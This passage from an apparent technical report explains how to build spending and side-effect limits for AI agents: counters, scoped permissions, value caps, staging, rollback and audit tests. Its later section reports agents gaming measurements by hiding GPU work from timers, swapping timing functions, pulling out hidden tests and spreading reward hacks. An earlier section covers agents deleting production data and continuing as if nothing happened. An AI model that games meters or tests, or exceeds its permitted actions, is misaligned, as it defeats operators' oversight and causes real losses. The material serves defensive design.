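Harm can also appear long after an action, when metering can no longer help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Among the reports that showed when users noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% noticed later, and 8% were still unaware when security researchers described the case. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone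 wrong.

Settlement can't repair the damage either. Where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether recovery was possible, 31% of cases were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% involved permanent loss. People are more likely to report serious accidents, so these shares don't describe agents' everyday mistakes.

A single call can cause serious damage. The founder of PocketOS, a software company, said that an agent deleted the production database and its backups with one request to the cloud provider, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. According to other reports, the company later recovered the data, but the outage lasted 30 hours. A limit of one deletion per run would have allowed that request.

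### Counting named actions

A program can cap how many times an agent performs a specific action, for example at 20 emails and five deletions per run. Each action adds exactly one to the count, so no estimate is needed, and the agent cannot exceed the limit if every email and deletion passes through the counter. Zhang's *Agent libOS* can build the count into the permission, which then expires after a set number of uses.

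Counting uses of a command fails if the agent can get the same effect another way. An agent barred from using the delete command `rm` can still remove the file with a line of Python. Zhong and colleagues found that filters that inspected commands without determining their effects contributed to 52 of the 290 reports. Every deletion goes through the file system, so counting deletions there avoids this problem.

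Limiting the number of calls also fails if one call can have an arbitrarily large effect. One email can have 10,000 recipients, and TechRadar's headline *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged accident that a few commands could have caused. The program should count recipients and files instead of calls. If it can't determine the number in advance, it can require the agent to list the files, or use a tool that rejects operations on more than a fixed number.

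### Limiting permissions and scope

Restricting what an agent can access limits its side effects without requiring anyone to count them or put a price on them. An agent with no direct or indirect access to the production database can't delete it, however badly it misjudges the task. The access token in the PocketOS case had reportedly been created for managing web domains but worked for any operation. A token limited to managing domains could not have deleted the database.

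*Agent libOS* also sets a ceiling for the whole task. An agent may act only if it has permission, the action falls under the ceiling, and a human has given any required approval. Approval can't replace a missing permission. An agent that starts another agent can't pass on more access than it has.

Scope limits don't prevent damage inside the permitted area. In 58% of the cases that Zhong and colleagues could classify, the harm stayed inside the agent's project folder, where a coding agent normally needs permission to write. Tight limits can also block legitimate work, such as running tests. When a command is blocked, many agent programs offer to rerun it without the restriction, and users who see this prompt often may switch the restriction off.

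### Capping the value at risk

An agent with permission to place orders can place one for $50,000 as easily as one for $50. Mohammadi proposes a cap on exposed value, meaning the loss that would remain after refunds and other recovery. Before each action, the program charges a cautious estimate of this loss to a ledger that all the agents share.

In a simulation, 50 purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and their company would tolerate a total loss of up to $250,000. On average, the company could recover 75% of an order's price. The program reserved 52% of the price, enough to cover the loss in 95% of cases. For a $20,000 order, the expected loss was $5,000 and the program reserved $10,400, so 24 such orders would fit within the $250,000 limit.

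When a price alert prompted all the agents to buy at once, limits on individual orders failed in all 300 runs, with losses averaging 2.4 times the tolerated amount. The shared cap held in every run. An attacker who divided a $1.5 million transfer into small orders got the full amount past the individual limits but only $459,000 past the shared cap. Stopping the agents once observed losses reached $250,000 worked less well than the shared cap. When losses were reported 50 time steps late, they reached 2.2 times the tolerated amount.

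The shared cap is hard only in the amounts the program charges. Suppose the price alert also makes orders harder to cancel, so that the company recovers 25% instead of 75%. The 24 orders then lose $360,000 on average, while the ledger still shows $249,600. Mohammadi tested several such errors:

| Error in the charges | Result |
|---|---|
| Charges are half the correct amount | Losses exceed the tolerance in 32% of runs |
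| Recovery falls from 75% to 25% for all orders at once | Losses exceed it in 59% of runs |
| Attackers label final transfers as refundable | Losses exceed it in 77% of runs |
| Charges are four times the correct amount | Agents complete only 5% of the proposed value |

Overcharging is safer than undercharging, because people can see when work is blocked but may not notice a loss. For an ordinary purchase, the program can charge the full price, which is the most the buyer can lose on the order itself. Only 12 of the $20,000 orders would then fit under the limit, but losses on those orders couldn't exceed it. In a test that mixed refundable and final orders, charging by type let the agents complete 1.8 times as much value as charging the full price. A leaked customer list has no full price to cap the loss, so the program would have to invent a maximum. The researchers chose the recovery rates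 used in the simulation, and it doesn't show how accurately anyone could price real side effects.

### Weighting actions by reversibility

Instead of a dollar value, a program can assign each action a number of points that depends on how hard the action is to undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort actions into five classes:

- no effect outside the agent;
- exactly restorable, because the program has a record of the earlier state and the agent can put it back;
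- compensable, meaning a further action gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost;
- hard to recover, for example because a person has to help;
- irreversible.

Suppose a developer converts such classes into points and gives the example agent a cap of 100 points per run.

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Read a record | 0 |
| Edit a file that has a saved version | 1 |
| Email a customer | 10 |
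| Delete a customer record | 20 |

The admission rule works as it does for money. An agent that edits 30 files and sends three emails has used 60 points. It can then delete two records, but the program refuses a third deletion. An agent that only deletes records can delete at most five.

A wrong weight defeats the cap without warning. Suppose the developer gives "archive a record" one point because users can restore archived records, but the service erases them after a day. The agent can then archive 100 records without exceeding a 100-point cap, and nobody notices the loss until someone looks for one of the records.

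A bulk action gets around the cap even if the weight is right for a single record. If the deletion tool accepts a search filter, deleting 48,000 matching records still counts as 20 points. If the program counted 20 points for each record, the total would be 960,000 and it would refuse the action.

Points also let an agent trade one kind of harm for another. Five deletions use as many points as ten emails, so an agent that sends no emails can make more deletions. A separate cap on deletions prevents this. tianpan.co recommends a similar arrangement, in which the program rejects an irreversible step regardless of how many tokens remain.

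Assigning the weights is difficult even for specialists. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed a selection, mostly by approving AI-proposed ratings, 75 of 148 ratings matched the original class and 67 were more severe. The mismatches show that the classes leave room for judgment, but they don't show which rating was right, because the two ratings aren't independent.

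The right weight can also depend on what the agent did earlier, since sending a message is riskier after the agent has read private data. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that treats outgoing actions as irreversible once the agent has read private data, unless every recipient is on an approved list. In recorded runs, this rule would have paused the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could trace. A rule that asked for approval only when an action wrote something would have paused it in 18. The first rule would have paused the other 11 only because it treats visiting a web page as a possible way to send data out.

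### Inspecting effects before they become permanent

Weights and counts estimate an action's side effects from its description. A program can limit side effects better if it can inspect the actual effects while it can still reject them.

In a dry run, a tool reports what it would do without doing it. A dry run of the bulk deletion would list 48,000 records, and the program could count all of them against the limit. The preview is reliable only if it changes nothing itself and the data stays the same until the real run. Deleting exactly the listed records, instead of running the filter again, removes the risk that changes to the data will affect which records are deleted. It can be hard to be sure that the preview itself changes nothing. Waghmare and Sufi note that a database command beginning with SELECT normally only reads data but can call a function that writes.

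Staging goes further by letting the agent do the work while keeping its changes separate from the real data. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them and shows the agent which files each command altered. They tested it on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command secretly did damage. The agent noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the destructive changes for part of the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and YoloFS cut the average number of user interruptions from 0.9 to 0.4 per task.

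A transaction treats several actions as a unit. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines it as a bounded series of steps that takes effect only if the result meets the task's conditions. Otherwise, the program rolls the steps back or compensates for them. Checking the steps together can catch problems that checking each one separately would miss. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a log containing a password, summarises it, and posts the summary to a team chat. Each step is normal, but together they may leak the password.

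Chen and colleagues' system, Cordon, makes file changes in a separate copy and puts outgoing messages in a queue. It records which results each action drew on, then checks the whole task before releasing anything. In 45 workflows designed to end in a violation, Cordon stopped all 45 in time, while imitations of existing defences stopped 14. One workflow deleted many files inside a permitted folder, and Cordon blocked it because the number of files exceeded a threshold. The researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how well it handles other risks.

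In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) describe a system that runs reversible actions immediately, such as booking a refundable hotel room, and holds irreversible ones until the rest of the transaction is ready. To measure what happens to messages that can't be recalled, they ran tasks that failed or were abandoned before completion, so no message should have been sent.

| Method | Messages wrongly sent, out of 500 |
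|---|---|
| No transaction | 500 |
| Compensating afterwards | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and retrying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the message in the wrong class | 300 |

The last row shows the wrong-weight problem again, because the system does not hold an email that somebody has labelled as reversible. Like Atomix, two older methods that also hold messages back sent none when the task did not succeed, but they needed 30 to 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. In a matching test where the task succeeded, every method delivered all 500 messages.

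Atomix has less of an advantage in recovering from faults. When each tool call had a 30% chance of failing, the agent using Atomix completed 57% of 30 customer service tasks without leaving errors behind. Restoring checkpoints achieved 53%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the other methods achieved at most 7%.

### Compensating for effects that have happened

If a program can't hold an action back, it may be able to counteract it afterwards, for example by cancelling a booking. *SagaLLM* (2025) brings this approach from databases to groups of agents. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step in advance and runs these actions in reverse order if something fails.

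Compensation, or undoing an action, needs its own budget reservation. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) calls an action reversible within budget *k* if undoing it costs at most *k*. The strong version requires this even for the worst outcome. If cancelling a booking could take two model calls and a $3.00 fee, the program has to reserve $3.48 of the $10.00 cap until the booking is final. If the cost of undoing an action has no acceptable maximum, the agent can ask a person before acting.

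Undoing an action can also destroy later work. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent changed a file, a second writer edited it, and a program then restored the original version. This erased the second writer's work in all eight tests. Merging the versions preserved that work when the edits were in different paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file alone. In another test, removing a table that the agent had added to a database also deleted a row that somebody had since put in it. After both the file restoration and the table removal, the data looked the same as before the agent acted, so a check that compared only those two states would have reported a perfect recovery.

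Few systems attempt any of this. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

### Effects that cannot be staged

Staging doesn't work when the agent needs a real response before it can continue. Atomix returns a notice that the message is queued, which is enough for a booking confirmation. But if the agent is asking a supplier for a price, the supplier can't answer until the message is sent.

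Delaying some actions is itself harmful. *UndoBench* (2026), a set of tests for recovery from failed actions, includes an urgent pager alert among its irreversible tasks. Holding the alert until the agent finishes could leave an emergency unattended.

Other effects take place as soon as the agent makes the request, because the outside service offers no way to hold them. When an agent reserves a hotel room through Atomix, the hotel sees the reservation and other guests cannot book the room in the meantime, even if the agent cancels a minute later. Reading can also have this problem, because a request to a web address may carry private data that nobody can take back.

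A transaction also can't release two irreversible actions at the same time if they involve different companies. If the first payment goes through and the second fails, the agent has stopped partway through a set of actions that depend on each other. Mohammadi and colleagues regard this as unavoidable unless the companies' own systems support a joint commitment. Without that support, Atomix can only retry, stop and record which actions went through.

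### General measures of impact

All of these methods need somebody to name the actions or effects that matter. Researchers in reinforcement learning have looked for a measure that covers side effects nobody listed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) suggested penalising an agent for changing its environment, or giving it an impact budget. Impact is hard to define because almost every useful action changes something, and some of those changes are the purpose of the task.

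Krakovna and colleagues developed relative reachability, which penalises an agent for reducing its ability to reach other states of its environment. Breaking a vase carries a penalty because it makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, while moving the vase to another shelf carries little or none.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) asks instead how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the formula. Let *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) be the most reward the agent could expect to collect for goal *i* if it took action *a* in situation *s*, with later rewards counting for less. Let *a*<sub>0</sub> be a baseline action, usually doing nothing. Then

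penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*<sub>0</sub>)|

and the agent maximises

*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × penalty(*s*, *a*) / scale(*s*),

where *R* is the reward for the task and *λ* sets how cautious the agent is. The scale can be the sum of the *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*<sub>0</sub>), so that the units of the goals don't matter.

Suppose there are two other goals, and doing nothing leaves 10 points attainable for each. Breaking down a door would lower the first to 4 and raise the second to 12. The penalty is 6 + 2 = 8 and the scale is 10 + 10 = 20, so with *λ* = 1, a task reward of 1 falls to 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. A slower route worth 0.9 that leaves both goals at 10 keeps its full value, so the agent takes it.

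The penalty covers gains as well as losses. This matters when an agent could disable its off-switch, because avoiding shutdown makes most goals easier to achieve, and a measure that counts only losses doesn't capture that. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) tested this in one of five gridworlds, small simulations in which an agent moves between squares. Others tested whether the agent would get a crate stuck in a corner or bump into a person. At suitable settings, AUP gave the best outcome in all five, relative reachability in three, and an agent with no penalty in two.

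Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli extended the method to larger simulations in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). They found that a single randomly generated goal was enough for the agent to complete its task while avoiding many side effects. Overman and Bayati replaced the goals with scores from overseers, such as smaller AI models. They adjusted *λ* after each bad outcome to keep the long-run rate of bad outcomes near a target, so the limit applies to the average.

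### Why a cap on measured impact is not a cap on harm

A developer could turn the AUP penalty into a budget by adding up the penalties and blocking any action that would take the total past a cap. The measured total would never exceed the cap, but it is calculated from *Q* values, which are the agent's estimates based on what it has learned about its environment. Deleting a company's backups would change no *Q* value, and so add no penalty, if the agent's model doesn't include the backups or if none of the chosen goals depends on them.

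Token estimates have this weakness too, but the provider's usage record corrects them within seconds. There is no comparable record for impact. The program can recalculate the *Q* values after the deletion, but because it will use the same model and goals, it will miss the same loss. The budget will therefore appear intact however much harm the agent has done.

Defenders of these measures can reply that they are meant to discourage damage the designers failed to anticipate, not to certify an exact amount of harm. No list of forbidden actions can do this. An action with large effects usually makes many goals easier or harder, including goals chosen at random, so the penalty can detect it even if nobody has described the harm. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, adds that an agent under such a penalty has less reason to accumulate power. Turner and colleagues argue that designers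 can correct a badly specified task before the damage becomes permanent if the agent preserves its ability to pursue the goal they intended.

The reply is a persuasive argument for using impact measures to choose between actions, though the evidence for AUP comes from simulations far simpler than a company's computer systems. An agent could rank the actions that its permissions and counts already allow, and ask a person about any with an unusually high penalty. A misjudged penalty would then lead to a worse choice or an unnecessary question, but it couldn't give the agent access to anything the hard limits forbid.

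## Checking whether an agent can profit from estimation and metering errors

An agent profits from an error if it gets more of a resource than the developer meant the cap to allow. How much it can gain depends on whether the error is in the estimate or the meter reading, because settlement replaces a wrong estimate with the measured cost, but the program has no other value to replace a wrong reading.

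### Why a wrong meter matters more than a wrong estimate

If the usage record is accurate, low estimates can push total spending past the cap only by the amount that calls in progress cost beyond their estimates. For example, if the program reserves $0.10 for each call but a call can cost $0.24, an agent that makes one call at a time can exceed its $10.00 cap by at most $0.14, however long it runs.

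The gain can still be large if many actions are in flight. With $5.00 left, the program would admit 50 of these calls at once, because their reservations add up to $5.00. They could cost $12.00 and bring the total to $17.00 before the program refused anything. Allowing only five calls in flight would reduce the worst overshoot to $0.70. This limit doesn't help if a single action, such as a big batch job, has an estimate that is far too low.

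Now suppose the estimates are sound but the ledger leaves out web searches, which cost one cent each. An agent that makes ten searches per typical call can make 69 calls before the program stops it. The ledger shows $9.83, but the bill is $16.73, even without counting the tokens that the search results add. With 20 searches per call, the bill would be $23.63. The agent gains this way on every call, and nothing in the ledger limits how much.

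A meter can also record an action but charge too little for it. Let *ρ* be the highest ratio of real cost to charged cost among all the actions the agent can take. If charged spending stays within the cap *B*, then

real spending ≤ *ρ* × *B*.

The average ratio gives no such guarantee, because the agent may use only the most undercharged action. Suppose the program charges a flat $0.01 for a tool whose real cost ranges from $0.002 to $0.05 and averages $0.01. The charge is fair on average, but an agent with $10.00 to spend could make 1,000 of the most expensive calls, which really cost $50.00. The charge for the unrecorded searches is zero, so *ρ* has no upper limit.

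### How ordinary choices pick out the errors

An agent can gain from errors in the estimates without looking for them. Suppose it has ten plans for the same task, each of which would really cost $1.00. The estimator is unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 20%. If the agent picks the plan with the lowest estimate, it also picks the one with the largest underestimate. The lowest of the ten estimates averages $0.69, so the chosen plan costs on average $0.31 more than its estimate, an overrun of 44% relative to the estimate. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

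The average overrun would be 11 cents with two plans and 50 cents with 100. It is smaller if the plans' real costs differ, because some of the plans with low estimates then do cost less. If the real costs also have a standard deviation of 20%, the average overrun with ten plans falls to 22 cents.

An agent that never sees the estimates can still benefit from their errors, because the program refuses plans with high estimates and admits those with low ones. Suppose $0.75 is left and the agent proposes a plan that would cost $1.00. The estimate is $0.75 or less about 11% of the time. If the agent rewords the plan after each refusal and each version gets a fresh estimate, the program admits one within ten attempts 67% of the time. Agents routinely retry after a refusal, which in this case amounts to searching for an underestimate.

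If every estimate is a guaranteed upper bound, the problem disappears, because even the lowest of ten estimates is at least as high as the cost of its own plan. Bounds that hold only with a stated probability protect less against selection, because if one is too low, an agent looking for the lowest-cost plan will tend to choose that plan.

### How training and past costs can widen the gap

Training can turn this accidental selection into learned behavior. Suppose an agent earns a reward for finishing a task within $0.30 and has two ways to finish it. One costs $0.40, and the meter records all of it. The other costs $0.60, but the meter records only $0.20. Only the second method earns the reward, so training makes the agent use it more often, even though it costs more. The same happens with estimates if the program enforces admission control during training, since plans with low estimates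 get more chances to succeed.

Experiments by Lamb and colleagues show that agents readily adapt to the unit a budget counts. In one setting, the budget counted steps, regardless of how much the agent did in each. The prompt advised agents to combine several calls to other software in one step. Agents trained only to succeed made about one call per step. Agents trained with some of the budget penalties made about 1.9 with a budget of ten steps, and 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. These averages include only runs that stayed within budget, which may exaggerate the rise under the ten-step budget, but the average for agents trained only to succeed was restricted in the same way.

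The agents had to save steps and the prompt recommended this method, so using it wasn't cheating. It would be a problem for a developer who used steps as a stand-in for money. Even without such training, step limits controlled spending poorly in Khan's tests.

An estimator that learns from the agent's own costs adds another weakness, because the agent's behaviour changes the estimates. Suppose each new estimate is 90% of the previous one plus 10% of the latest measured cost, starting from $0.1425. If the agent then makes 20 short calls that cost $0.03 each, the estimate falls to about $0.044. A call that costs the maximum of $0.24 would overrun its reservation by almost $0.20. This can happen without the agent planning it, because many runs begin with short prompts and get more expensive as the history grows, so the estimates lag behind the costs.

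Settlement still limits the gain to calls in progress, and the estimate rises again after a few expensive calls. However, two kinds of error can persist. If the meter leaves out a charge, an estimator that learns from the meter's readings leaves it out too. If an estimate is too high, the agent may avoid that kind of action, so the program never collects the measurements that would correct the estimate. The safest use of past costs is to choose a lower output cap for a call, as described earlier.

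### When the agent supplies the estimate

The cost of some actions is hard for anyone but the agent to estimate, so a developer may ask the agent to declare it. The declaration that most benefits the agent depends on how the program uses the number.

| What the program does with the declared cost | Declaration that helps the agent |
|---|---|
| Admits the action if the number fits, then lets it run | Too low |
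| Stops the action at the number and returns what is unused | Too high |
| Stops the action at the number and charges all of it | Close to the most it expects to need |

An agent that declares too high a cost also ties up money while the action runs. This matters little if the agent has its own budget, but under a shared cap it can keep other agents from starting work.

Supercomputer centres have long experience with declared costs, because their users state how long each job will run when they submit it to a queue. In *Backfilling Using System-Generated Predictions Rather Than User Runtime Estimates*, Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson describe the most common way of ordering the queue. Jobs start in order of arrival, but a short job may jump ahead into a gap if this doesn't delay the jobs ahead of it, or at least the first of them. Planning this depends on when running jobs will end, so the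 scheduler kills any job that exceeds its stated time.

Users therefore have reasons to state both short times, which fit into more gaps, and long ones, which keep their jobs from being killed. The designers expected these opposing incentives to produce accurate estimates, but repeated studies found the estimates inaccurate. Under a strict kill rule, no job can run longer than its stated time, so every recorded error is either an overestimate or a job that the system cut off.

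This is useful for a budget because stopping an action at its declared cost makes that cost an upper bound, whether or not the agent was honest. For a model call, the declared number of output tokens can serve as the output cap, so a declaration that is too low truncates the answer instead of causing an overrun. The declared number is still a poor forecast, and Tsafrir and colleagues propose that the scheduler make its own predictions for planning. An agent's program can do the same and use the declared number only as a stopping point.

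This works only for actions that the program can stop, so it doesn't cover purchases or deletions.

A low declaration isn't evidence that an agent is trying to win admission. Lin and colleagues found the optimism mentioned earlier in all 20 combinations of five models and four kinds of task, even though the agents' answers had no effect on how much they could spend. Within a task, weaker models were generally more optimistic.

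It is also hard to train agents to give better estimates. When Lin and colleagues rewarded a small model for accurate estimates without first showing it examples, the model either called every task impossible or exploited the reward with answers in an invalid format. When they showed it examples first, its estimated ranges contained the true cost in 47% of cases.

The same study found that stopping a run when the agent called the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A developer who adopts this rule should be careful about training the agent under it. If the agent earns rewards only for finished tasks, answering "impossible" never earns one, so training may remove the answer the rule depends on.

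### Limits that held while the real resource ran over

Ethereum stops every transaction at its gas limit, but gas only approximates the work that the network's computers do. In 2016, attackers slowed the network with operations that used little gas but caused a lot of work. Ethereum's developers responded that October by raising the gas required for several operations, including reading a stored value, which went from 50 units to 200.

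Pricing an operation correctly requires measuring the resources it uses. *An Adaptive Gas Cost Mechanism for Ethereum* (2017) describes a way to do this by running the code behind each operation separately. The method has to explore every path an operation can take through that code, because different paths use different amounts of resources.

Even after some gas prices rose, certain patterns of operations could still take far more processor time than their price suggests, as the later study *Broken Metre* showed, according to the survey *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026). An attacker could use these patterns to cheaply overload the computers that check transactions. The survey recommends treating gas prices as measurements that need updating.

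Prices can also become outdated without an attack. Heimbach and Babel (2026), in *EVM Workloads in the Wild*, sampled 3,000 blocks (batches of transactions) a day throughout 2025 from Ethereum and from Base, a network built on top of it. On Ethereum, writing to storage accounted for 34.9% of the gas that programs used. On Base, reading from storage accounted for 29.2% and computation for 24.3%. Ethereum's mix also shifted towards computation after the network doubled its gas limit per block. A single number with fixed relative prices can't fit all these mixes, and Heimbach and Babel conclude that their measurements support metering each resource separately.

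A budget in points has this weakness as well, as the earlier trade between deletions and emails showed.

Operating systems have had a different fault. They measured the work but charged it to the wrong program. *Secretly Monopolizing the CPU Without Superuser Privileges* (Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson, 2007) showed that an ordinary program could take any share of the processor's time without an administrator's rights. On some systems, the list of running programs showed it using none, and its time was charged to another program or to none. The paper also presents a Linux patch that removed the problem with a negligible slowdown. Agents that share an API key can cause the same confusion, because the provider's record shows only their combined spending.

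These cases show that a sufficiently underpriced action can defeat a limit that works as designed. The people who exploited Ethereum's prices were looking for such actions, so the cases don't show how likely an AI agent is to find one.

### What AI agents have done

The clearest evidence comes from AI systems that write programs for graphics processors (GPUs). In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model by rewarding it for programs that ran faster than a reference version. The timer, from the KernelBench benchmark, tracked only one of the queues in which a GPU can run work. In 82 of 250 tasks, the model's program moved work to other queues, where the timer missed it. The timer recorded an 18-fold speed-up, although the computation was no faster.

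Instructions in the prompt weren't enough to stop this, so the researchers changed the timer to wait for every queue to finish. They also blocked several other tricks, such as returning stored results or shrinking the problem. The trained model's programs then ran 3.12 times as fast as the reference on average, with a median of 1.42.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a later benchmark of 235 GPU tasks, reports similar behaviour by agents that wrote and tested code over many rounds. Some hid work from the timer. Others computed a result during the correctness check and returned the stored copy during the timed run. Some replaced the timing functions.

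These two reports show agents exploiting a resource meter. Running time was a score to improve, not a cap, so neither report shows an agent getting past a limit. But a time limit that relied on the same timers would have failed in the same way, because the hidden work wouldn't have counted towards it. The result doesn't depend on what the model intended, because the training rewarded low readings, and a reading falls when the timer misses work as well as when the work gets faster.

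Other recent evidence concerns tests and graders, so it only suggests what agents might do with a budget. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 11 hours. Counting cheating attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. METR's examples show the model extracting hidden tests and answers, not exceeding time or spending limits.

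*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do what they believe a grader rewards. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They then made copies of each version and trained each copy on one of two sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants the task finished. In one test, the model could finish the task only by breaking an explicit promise.

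| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. If a reward depends on staying within a measured budget, the meter is part of the grader, so a model like this might try harder to keep the reading low than to limit its actual resource use. However, Højmark and colleagues tested coding style and honesty, without a resource limit. They also used intermediate versions of o3 that had not gone through safety training.

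If one agent finds a way to profit from an error, it could matter more if other agents copy it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested 20,111 agents on programming problems with a faulty test that correct code couldn't pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. In one experiment, agents shared a record of their teammates' work, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

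Rejecting the cheat had a limited effect. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and two after two warnings. The model also made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

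All of Vaid's tasks involved a faulty test, so the experiments don't show that budget exploits spread. Such exploits could plausibly spread if agents share a log in which an undercharged action appears as accepted, because other agents could learn the method from the log and conclude that it's allowed. A developer who finds such an action should correct the charge and post a warning where the agents will read it, since marking the old entry as rejected may not be enough.

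### Closing the gaps

Charging the measured cost keeps estimation errors from adding up. If the program charged the estimated cost instead, the agent choosing among ten plans would pay about $0.69 for every $1.00 of work, so a $10.00 cap would allow more than $14 of real spending.

The meter has to cover every resource the agent can use. One way to check this is to match each type of charge on an invoice to an entry in the ledger. In the earlier example, the web searches would show up as a charge without an entry. If a resource has no stable price, capping its use separately is safer than converting it into dollars or points.

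The agent must not be able to change the meter or the ledger. *SOL-ExecBench* runs each submission in a separate process so that one submission can't affect the next. A submission might still change the timer for its own run, so the benchmark also checks the timing functions for changes before and after the run.

Reservations should be worst-case bounds, which stay sound however the agent chooses among its plans. Average costs are still useful for planning.

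Even a protected meter can be wrong, so it helps to compare it with something that doesn't depend on it. *SOL-ExecBench* calculates the shortest time in which the hardware could do a task:

minimum time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak computing speed) and (bytes moved ÷ memory speed).

A measured time below this minimum triggers an inspection. It doesn't prove cheating, because the formula depends only on the size of the data, and a program can sometimes do less work when the data has a convenient structure.

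Model calls have a minimum cost too. Even at the cached price, a prompt of 40,000 tokens costs $0.012, so a lower charge in the ledger must be wrong. That check would miss a record that left out the output, so the program can also count the tokens in the text it received. The record should never show fewer output tokens than that count.

Two meters are independent only if they can't both miss the same thing. Li and colleagues repeated any measurement that showed a speed-up of more than three times, or more than twice the previous best, on another GPU of the same type, and accepted the result if the two measurements differed by less than 10%. This was a good check for random disturbances in one machine, but it would not have exposed the hidden queues by itself, because the same timer would have missed the same work on the second GPU. Likewise, a spending dashboard that reads the agent's ledger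 will always agree with the ledger, even when the ledger omits a charge.

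## Testing that a limit holds

Before a budget program controls a real agent, somebody has to approve it, and that person needs a written claim precise enough for a test to disprove. Watching an agent stop at its limit is not enough, because a program that checks spending only after each call also stops the agent, but slightly late.

### The claim to ask for

The claim should name the resource, the period, the assumptions and the largest possible overshoot. For the example agent, it could read:

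> The provider's total charges for the agent's model calls never exceed $10.00, from the first call until somebody deletes the agent. This assumes that the provider bills no more input tokens than the program counted and no more output tokens than the cap, that usage records are complete, and that prices do not rise.

The claim also lists for the approver what it doesn't cover, such as web search fees and anything the agent deletes. If the limit is soft, the claim needs a different last line, such as "The total can exceed $10.00 by up to $0.24 for each call in progress."

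Product documentation is often vaguer. Docker promises that a run stops "when a ceiling is crossed" but doesn't say how far past the ceiling the run can go.

### Eight tests

Each test tries to break one of the assumptions or the program's bookkeeping.

| Test | How to run it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Undercounted input | Send nested tool schemas, unusual scripts and an image encoded as text | The provider counts more input tokens than the program did |
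| Cap too small for any call | Set a cap of $0.20 when a call can cost $0.24 | Any charge at all |
| Parallel starts | With $0.30 left, let eight agents request a $0.24 call at once | More than one call starts |
| Cancelled stream | Cut off a response halfway | The ledger shows less than the provider charged |
| Crash before settlement | Kill the program after the provider responds, then restart it | The reservation has vanished without a charge |
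| Retry | Make the first attempt time out after the provider has done the work | The provider charges twice and the ledger shows one charge |
| Price change | Raise prices by 20% during a run | The program keeps charging the old prices |
| Silent meter | Remove the usage record from every response | The program records a cost of zero and carries on |

Testers can run most of these tests against a simulated provider, a stand-in server whose prices, delays and usage records they control. The simulator tracks the true charges, so testers can compare its total with the ledger. The first test needs the real provider, because a simulator can't show how that provider counts tokens.

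In that first test, the tester should compare estimated and measured input tokens separately from total cost, since a short response can hide an input undercount in the total. An image sent as encoded text would be a good test input. In one incident in Khan's catalogue, a program sent a single image this way and it came to 254,201 input tokens, which would cost $0.76 at $3 per million.

The parallel test works only if the calls together can cost more than the remaining budget. For example, Khan's unlocked Python counter overspent at the two smaller of four caps but passed the test at the two larger ones.

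In the crash test, the tester should kill the program at several points, because different records exist at each. In Zhang's *Agent libOS*, a crash between recording an action's outcome and settling its cost leaves an unresolved reservation, which should still exist after the restart.

The price test matters most for programs that calculate costs themselves. Lens' *Spending limits* describes a platform that calculates most costs from token counts and a built-in price list, which goes out of date when a provider changes its prices. For OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many models, the platform instead uses the charge stated in each response.

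### What a very small cap reveals

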